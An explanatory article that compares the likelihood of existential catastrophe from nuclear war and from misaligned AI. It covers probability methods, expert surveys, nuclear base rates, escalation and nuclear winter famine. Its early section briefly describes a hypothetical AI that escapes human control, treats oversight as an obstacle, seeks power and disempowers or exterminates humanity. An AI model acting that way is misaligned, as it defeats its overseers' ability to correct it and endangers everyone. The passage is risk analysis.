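# Nuclear war and unfriendly AI: how likely is each to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and why growth curves say little about the second

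## What is being compared, and what does a probability of catastrophe mean?

Nuclear war and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) are two dangers researchers discuss when they ask how human civilisation could end. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and governments and scientists have studied their effects for decades, while the danger from AI is a newer public concern. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could kill everyone, that many other researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely. People deciding where to direct money and effort often want to rank the two dangers, so they ask for a probability for each. These probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of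 outcome over the same period.

Nuclear war here means a large exchange of warheads between states. Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Most of the danger to the rest of the world comes from nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim sunlight for years, and harvests would fail far from the fighting. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise and how severe the famine would be.

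A misaligned AI (older writing calls it "unfriendly AI") is a system that pursues goals its makers and humanity would not endorse. Such a system could cause a catastrophe, even without malice, if it planned better than people do, had the means to act in the world, and escaped human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that extra resources and continued operation can help a system reach a quite different objective, but that not every capable system must seek power. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, remakes the environment on a vast scale, and drives people extinct through indifference. People could also lose control gradually, as institutions hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. A terrorist using AI to design a pathogen is a different danger, because the system is doing what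 its user wants.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the plainest of the three terms and means that no humans remain. "Global catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Most forecasting studies define it as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million people.

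An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) to explain why such catastrophes deserve a separate name. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far bigger, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a lasting dystopia as existential catastrophes.

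A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be far above the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. There would be about as many survivors as there were people in the mid-1970s. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually recover even from complete collapse after a thermonuclear war, and he argues that anyone who predicts otherwise must explain what would prevent recovery. The same war could still be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a much smaller population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology.

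Suppose that AI systems permanently take control of the world's governments, armies and economy. Nobody starves, and people may even live comfortably, but they can never again change the direction of their civilisation. Too few people die for this to count as a global catastrophe in the forecasters' sense, but it may still be an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki call it permanent human disempowerment. However much people delegate to machines, the term does not apply while they have a realistic way to take the decisions back.

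This mismatch affects any ranking of the two risks, because a survey question about deaths will cover almost every nuclear war worth worrying about but miss some of the AI outcomes that worry people most. Researchers still have a practical reason to ask about deaths, because deaths can be counted, while permanence is much harder to establish. Greaves observes that someone living just after a seemingly permanent takeover could not be certain that it would last.

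She also notes that if other beings replaced humans, and were intelligent, sentient and flourishing, the replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. This matters more for AI than for war, and it means that two people may expect the same events but report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

### Probability without a frequency

When an insurer puts a driver's chance of a crash at 5% a year, that probability is a frequency, based on counting crashes among thousands of similar drivers. Nobody can count human extinctions this way, because none has happened and nobody would be left to record a second. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world are not open to experimental test, "or at least, not more than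 once". Even a long record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors can examine it, so it will lack any event that would have wiped them out.

The remaining option is subjective probability, a number for how confident a person is that something will happen. Bostrom means the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. His example is a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell has good reason to stay outside, even if the cave is empty. A person begins with some degree of belief, called a prior, and Bayes' theorem determines how far each new piece of evidence should move it. Others can criticize the resulting number by challenging the prior or the reading of the evidence. Evidence about extinction is scarce, so the number depends heavily on the prior.

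Checking the numbers is harder still. For short-range questions, researchers can check whether about a tenth of the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance happened. No such test exists for extinction, and betting cannot replace it. Bostrom remarked in a footnote to an earlier paper, *Existential risks*, that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the bettor could never collect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The forecasters get a score within days, and the method is meant to make careful thought their best strategy. But the score measures closeness to other good forecasters, so it cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

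A single figure also doesn't show how uncertain the estimator was. Rowe and Beard mention one estimate for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia with a 90% range from 0.001% to 7% a year. The high upper end of that range is a reason to pay attention, but they warn that policymakers tend to reduce such a range to one value or ignore the risk because the range is so wide.

### Where the numbers come from

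In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) surveyed how researchers put numbers on existential risks. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods on several criteria. Their ratings for rigour are informal judgements of how well each method uses the limited evidence.

| Method | How it yields a number | Rigour |
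|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general premises, such as our likely position in the whole of human history | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project the rate of past events, or multiply the chances of each step in a chain | Low |
| Fault trees | Work backwards from a failure through the combinations of faults that could cause it | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but let the causes depend on one another | Medium to high |
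| Adapted scientific models | Extend an existing model of climate, epidemics or asteroids to extreme cases | High |
| Individual judgement | One person weighs the evidence and names a figure | Low to medium |
| Opinion surveys | Pool the separate answers of many people | Medium |
| Weighted aggregation | Pool answers, but give more weight to people with better records | Low to medium |
| Structured elicitation | Experts compare reasons, often anonymously, and revise their estimates | Medium to high |
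| Prediction markets | Read the probability from the price at which people trade | Medium |

No method came out best overall, and researchers have used different methods for different hazards, which makes the hazards harder to rank. They had approached nuclear war through historical rates, fault trees and expert opinion, while every source in the review that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. A nuclear figure and an AI figure may therefore rest on quite different kinds of work. Even estimates made with the same method can disagree. Beard and colleagues found two estimates of the risk that laboratory research causes a pandemic which differed more than ten-millionfold, although both used the same toy model.

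### Two formulas

One piece of arithmetic splits an existential risk into two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(existential catastrophe | event)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a large nuclear war and a 5% chance that such a war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The combined probability is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. A 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 50% chance that it would be permanent also give 1%. The totals match, but the first depends on judgements about diplomacy and crop yields, and the second on judgements about how future machines will behave. Both factors in each calculation must refer to the same event. If the 20% covers any use of a nuclear weapon while the 5% assumes thousands of warheads, the product is too high.

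For AI the formula may need another term. Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of reaching an existential outcome with no civilisation-scale catastrophe along the way:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential | catastrophe) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Slow disempowerment belongs in that last term. For nuclear war, that term is practically zero, because a nuclear war could hardly ruin humanity's future without first being a disaster.

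Very small values in either formula are suspect. Bostrom notes that the chance of a hidden flaw in an analysis can easily exceed the tiny risk it estimates. If a calculation puts a danger at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the danger would be one in a thousand, then the possible error alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original figure.

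The other formula turns an annual risk into a risk over many years. Researchers call the annual chance, given that the event has not happened yet, the hazard rate. If it is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the event happens at some point is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the hazard is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding the event over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 0.99^74, or about 48%, so the chance of the event is about 52%. Adding the yearly hazards would give 74%. At 2% a year, the formula gives 78%, but addition gives an impossible 148%. Addition is close to correct for small hazards. At 0.1% a year, it gives 7.4% and the formula gives 7.1%.

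A probability over a long period can also be converted to a yearly rate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* does this for forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which 169 forecasters judged nuclear, AI and other risks. The analysis had to leave out answers of exactly zero, which 7 of 163 forecasters gave for extinction through AI and 10 of 161 gave for extinction through nuclear war. A prior of zero is strange because, under Bayes' theorem, no evidence could raise it.

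Both directions assume that the hazard is the same every year. For nuclear war, that is a rough average over calm years and crises. For AI, it may be badly wrong, because AI could be a threshold hazard, with a risk close to zero until systems reach a certain capability. If there were no danger for 20 years, then a 10% risk each year for seven years, then none again, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7, which is also about 52%. The same figure for the century can therefore describe a steady risk or a short, very dangerous period.

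### Medians and means

Studies that survey many people usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. A few extreme replies barely change it. They change the mean more, and when the typical answer is small they mostly raise it, because someone who disagrees with a typical answer of 5% can go only 5 points lower but up to 95 points higher. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 14%.

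Real surveys show the same gap between median and mean. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 655 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 14.4%. The gap closes when answers are less skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar question put to a self-selected audience at Harvard, where the median fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. Anyone using the mean for that reason still has to consider whether the few very high answers deserve that much trust.

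*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% as a mean "extinction risk", although the researchers were asked about disempowerment as well as extinction.

Beard and colleagues warn that medians cause another problem when they are multiplied in the two-step split. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then prove existential at 90%, 10% and 50% respectively. Both medians are 50%, so their product is 25%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

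## How likely is a large nuclear war this century?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Two events give little basis for estimating a frequency, so researchers who want to estimate the chance of a large nuclear war, the first factor in the two-step formula, also look at close calls, expert expectations, and the history of ordinary wars.

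### Base rates

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. It is hard to decide which cases are comparable, and statisticians call the chosen set the reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in war twice in 81 years, which gives a base rate of 2.5% a year. Counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, because one country bombed both in a single campaign, gives 1.2%. The base rate of large nuclear wars is zero, because there has never been one.

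Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made all these choices, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it. Zero was the most common answer, since the two bombings killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters also reached zero by excluding the Second World War as an outlier. One team said these choices could change the final estimate tenfold or more.

The best count of large nuclear wars so far is zero. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki do not much resemble an exchange between two nuclear-armed states, because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study published by the Carnegie Endowment, adds that Japan did not know the weapon existed, so the threat of it could not have forced a surrender. A count of zero does not mean the probability is zero, and there are two standard ways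 to estimate the probability from it.

Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that, before anyone looked at the record, every annual probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. If an event happened in s of the past n years, its probability next year is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no events in 81 years, the rule gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. After n years without an event, the probability of at least one in the next m years is 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Over the 74 years to 2100, that is 1 − 82/156, or about 47%. A constant annual hazard of 1.2% would give 59%, but the rule gives less because each further year without an event lowers the estimate.

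Much of that 47% comes from the starting assumption that a 90% annual chance of nuclear war is as plausible as a 1% chance. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on probabilities near 0% and 100%. With the same record, it gives 0.6% for next year and about 28% by 2100. Neither calculation uses any knowledge of nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule would give the same 1.2% for any event that didn't happen between 1945 and 2026.

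The other method, the rule of three, gives the highest hazard that the record leaves plausible. The chance of 81 years without a war, (1 − p)^81, is below 5% if the annual hazard p is above roughly 3/81, or 3.7%. This limit is loose, because 81 years without a war are compatible both with a hazard of 3.7% a year, which would make a nuclear war by 2100 about 94% likely, and with a hazard of 0.01% a year, which would make one less than 1% likely. The survivorship problem is mild here, because most people would survive a war that killed 10 million and could include it in the record.

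### Close calls

Counting only wars leaves out the times when one nearly began. In October 1962 the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and the two governments were close to war for thirteen days. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. There may have been another close call in autumn 2022. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from that time, which gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops at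 Kherson.

To turn such incidents into an estimate, a forecaster multiplies two numbers:

annual chance of war ≈ close calls per year × chance that a close call becomes a war

Suppose there have been 10 close calls in 81 years, each with a 2% chance of ending in war. The annual chance is then about 0.25%. With 20 close calls and a 10% chance each, it is about 2.5%. Both sets of inputs are invented, but either would be hard to disprove.

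The count of incidents is uncertain because they differ so much. The Cuban crisis involved heads of government for days, while Petrov's alarm lasted minutes, and his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to fire. Some incidents also remain secret. The public learned only decades later that American ships had harassed a Soviet submarine during the Cuban crisis without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

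The chance that a close call escalates is even harder to estimate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten close calls that all ended peacefully are still consistent with a chance of war as high as 26% in each. People can also disagree about whether those peaceful endings show luck or working safeguards. Governments learn from close calls too. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the 1962 crisis, so the risk in that crisis is a poor guide to the risk in the next one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters with higher estimates tended to give close calls more weight. One team warned that adjusting a base rate of zero to account for close calls was "going to end up being very subjective".

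Close calls show that the risk was not negligible, which a count of peaceful years cannot show, but they aren't enough to estimate it to within a factor of ten. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a close call that went wrong would end with one detonation and no large war.

### What experts expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The specialists estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800 worldwide, far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

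The 110 experts had at least five years' experience in nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Another 41 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

Participants answered in 2024, with about 21 years to go. A 5% chance over 21 years is equivalent to a chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24%, each year. If that rate held for the 74 years to 2100, the total probability would be about 16.5%. Williams and colleagues summarise older surveys, which can be roughly compared with this one by converting their answers in the same way.

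| Who answered | Event | Median answer | Per year | By 2100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% | 40% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | 81% |
| 401 members of the American public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 10% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 16.5% |
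| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% | 3.5% |

The first two rows are higher partly because they cover even a single use of a nuclear weapon in war. No nuclear attack occurred in the decade after 2005, but this is only slight evidence against the 2005 experts' forecast of 20%, which implied an 80% chance of no attack.

The estimates also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts' estimates in 2024 ranged from 1% to 18.5%. If the annual risk stayed constant, those figures would rise to 3.5% and 51% by 2100. Participants with high estimates pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, new military technology and weakening arms control. Those with low estimates stressed that deterrence had held since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at large cities.

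Williams and colleagues also asked which events would change participants' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill 500 people in a year before 2030, and would roughly triple their estimate if it did. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the chance was 25% and the multiplier 2.3. An accidental detonation would leave the median estimate unchanged, though about 15% of participants would lower theirs because they thought the shock might push governments to act. Such conditional questions are hard to answer consistently. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another or their own written reasons, and the researchers discarded those answers.

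Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are clearly more reliable. The experts know more about the weapons and the governments, but people who already think the danger of nuclear war is high may be more likely to choose to work on it. The superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within about six months. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

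### Escalation, step by step

If forecasts for 2045 are hard because they cover too many possible wars, a precisely described crisis should be easier to forecast. The Carnegie pilot study tested this in three workshops in 2024 on US conflict with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, experts on the countries concerned and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

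Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to a higher one, and could allow for a crisis that skipped stages. The stages after the opening crisis were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state. The organisers multiplied the chances along each route and added the results.

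The participants' answers differed by many orders of magnitude. In one Chinese scenario, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis were replayed every second, the average wait for an all-out war would be about 11 seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

Multiplication explains part of this. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance ends up with one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% ends up with one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. But participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, each participant's figures implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely, yet in every scenario participants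 named at least five different routes as the most likely. Expertise made no difference to the estimates. The estimates varied so widely that the organisers could not say whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

Answers varied less on what would happen after the first nuclear use. About two-thirds implied that the war would most likely stop there, less likely go on to an American nuclear response, and least likely end in all-out war. If that is right, any nuclear use is a good deal more likely than a large nuclear war. The workshops counted even a test explosion outside the adversary's own territory as "use".

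These figures are probabilities *given* a crisis, so comparing them with the 5% by 2045 requires an estimate of how often such crises occur. They still cast some doubt on the surveys. People who answer a single broad question tend to choose familiar whole percentages, which may make their estimates look closer together than their reasoning would put them.

### Is war in decline?

A nuclear war would most likely start as a conventional war. If wars between powerful states are becoming rarer, the danger is probably falling, and estimates that average over the whole period since 1945 may be too high. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that such wars have become rarer. The great powers fought one another for centuries but have not done so directly since the Korean War. Pinker credits trade, democracy, international organisations and changed attitudes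 to violence more than nuclear deterrence.

The sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), fitted a curve to the larger wars between states since 1823. On that curve, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. With a tail like this, decades can pass without a very large war even if the underlying risk has not changed, and the average of past wars is a poor guide to the next big one.

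Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this case against Pinker in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They studied two thousand years of conflicts and estimated that the true average death toll is at least three times the average in the record, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst cases. They also found that the gaps between the largest conflicts look memoryless, meaning that a long quiet spell does not make the next great war more or less likely.

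Clauset tested whether war has declined by comparing the real record from 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories in which wars break out at a constant rate and their sizes always come from the same distribution. Neither the violence between 1914 and 1945 nor the quiet afterward was unusual among the simulated histories. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

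This result does not rule out a fall in the risk. There have been so few great wars that the test could easily miss even a substantial drop in their rate. Clauset says that his result does not count against the proposed causes of the peace, and Pinker never claimed that another great war was impossible. They disagree about how much weight to give a plausible explanation that cannot be confirmed statistically. Someone convinced that trade and democracy restrain governments can reasonably estimate a risk below the historical rate, but the statistics alone do not justify a lower estimate.

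Nuclear weapons may have made wars between great powers rarer, through deterrence, while making the worst possible war far deadlier. A curve fitted mostly to wars fought without such weapons cannot capture both effects. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before, but such small numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

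### The situation in late 2026

One of those six conflicts was between two nuclear-armed states. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The case can support either side of the argument about close calls. Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine is approaching its fifth anniversary, and the United States and Iran have settled into rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

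SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) puts that at roughly 130 more than a year earlier. More than 2,000 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile. These totals are better evidence of how bad a war would be than of whether one will start. The world had more than five times as many warheads in the mid-1980s, and no nuclear war followed.

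New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied, and that President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

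The three largest nuclear powers could still avoid a rapid build-up. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) puts all three below the old limit of 700 launchers. The United States had 659 and Russia had 540 when they last exchanged figures, in 2022, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492. He proposes that each president simply promise to stay under 700. Satellites could check the number of launchers without inspections, but the promise would not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

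American nuclear planning is changing too. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes Pentagon plans to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Giving less weight to destroying those forces could ease the pressure for a larger arsenal. But the emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes could make the United States more reliant on threats to start a nuclear war. How that emphasis affects the risk of a large war depends on whether a limited exchange would stay limited. Most answers in the Carnegie workshops implied that it would, but this has never been tested.

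Late in 2025 the United States and Russia also threatened to resume nuclear testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made the same declaration in 2022 (Arms Control Association 2026, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*).

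All this happened after Williams and colleagues closed their surveys in 2024, so their medians may be out of date. Summits between adversaries would not have changed the median participant's estimate, which suggests that the Shenzhen summit should change little. The effect of New START's end is harder to judge, because some participants with high estimates had already cited the weakening of arms control. Raising their estimates further for the treaty's expiry would partly count the same worry twice.

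## Could a nuclear war end humanity?

The blasts and fires of a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity would survive them. In the largest war that Lili Xia and colleagues modelled in 2022, 4,400 warheads strike the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe and kill 360 million people directly. Each warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The direct deaths equal about 5% of the world's population in 2010, the year the study's food data describe. The second factor in the two-step formula, the chance that a large war becomes an existential catastrophe, therefore depends mainly on whether smoke from the fires would cause a worldwide famine.

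### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, and its blast wave starts more by breaking gas lines and wrecking buildings. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, sets out a way to estimate what those fires would emit:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

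If a fire covers 10 square kilometres with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of the fuel burns, and 1% of it turns into soot, the fire produces 4,000 tonnes of soot. Halving all four quantities cuts that to 250 tonnes, so modest disagreements about each one can produce a very large disagreement about the total.

The amount of fuel in a city is one of the least certain quantities. A survey of American cities found averages of 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, compared with about 39 in Hiroshima and about 156 in Hamburg, which burned after an air raid in 1943. Dense fuel makes a firestorm more likely. A firestorm is a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and sends its smoke up in a single column. Researchers who studied the fires of the Second World War concluded that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once,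 little wind, and at least 1.3 square kilometres on fire. The National Academies knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most climate studies assume that every detonation starts a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki casts doubt on that assumption. It covered only about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn. But ordinary wind-driven fires may send smoke just as high, so a city without a firestorm could still add to the cooling.

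How high the smoke rises matters as much as how much of it there is. Rain washes smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, in about a week. The stratosphere above it is dry, and particles stay there for a year or more. Sunlight also heats soot, which makes it rise further. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. The National Academies estimated that 28% of the particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Only about 2.5% of that smoke was soot, whereas some simulations of nuclear war model the smoke as pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

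How long the soot would last is also uncertain. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues calculated an e-folding time of 8.7 years, which is the time it takes the amount of soot to shrink to about 37% of its initial value. Earlier models gave 4 to 6.5 years. After a decade, 32% of the soot would remain if the e-folding time were 8.7 years, and 8% if it were 4 years.

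### One war, opposite results

Mills and colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons. They started from about 5 million tonnes of soot, which rose into the stratosphere and cooled the whole planet. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), but none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke instead of assuming how much soot there would be and how high it would rise. Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, about a quarter less than Mills and colleagues had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it.

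As a check, Reisner and colleagues also placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up in their climate model, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. The two camps therefore agree fairly well about what soot at that height would do to the climate, but disagree about the fires, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also explains.

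Much of that disagreement is about how much fuel there is to burn. Reisner's team assumed roughly 10 kilograms per square metre, because Indian and Pakistani cities contain a great deal of concrete. Critics thought this far too low. In 2019 the team tried 726 kilograms per square metre and got a firestorm, but it still lifted little soot, which some critics find hard to reconcile with photographs of the smoke over Hiroshima. Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war with different software in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). Their results fell between those of Reisner's team and its critics. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot stayed low in the atmosphere and had no lasting effect on the climate. With hotter fires, more soot rose high into the atmosphere and the cooling was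 greater.

The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt that a hundred small bombs would cause a global famine. It is much weaker evidence about a war between the United States and Russia, with thousands of larger warheads and many kinds of target. Nobody has shown that the smoke from those fires would also stay low.

Each side suspects the other's motives. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally played it down. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament noted that much of the research on nuclear winter comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. Both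 suspicions may be fair, but neither helps determine how high the smoke would rise.

The National Academies did not side with either camp. Their committee ran no models of its own and did not consider radioactive fallout, which was outside its assignment. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well but understand much less about how countries would use the weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Because each step adds uncertainty, the committee thought nobody could yet precisely predict the consequences of any particular war. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish its assessment in 2027.

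### From darkness to famine

If a US–Russian war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, sunlight at the surface would fall by about 75% in the first couple of years and average temperatures would drop by nearly 10°C, the climate scientist Joshua Coupe told the earth science magazine Eos. Rainfall would fall by more than half. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age.

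Xia and colleagues fed simulated weather of this kind into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories harvested from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes the loss reached 50%, and with 150 million tonnes it was about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

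| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

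The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last column is based on the assumption that international food trade stops, that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year, and that they eat half the grain now fed to livestock. Each country is then assumed to give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest.

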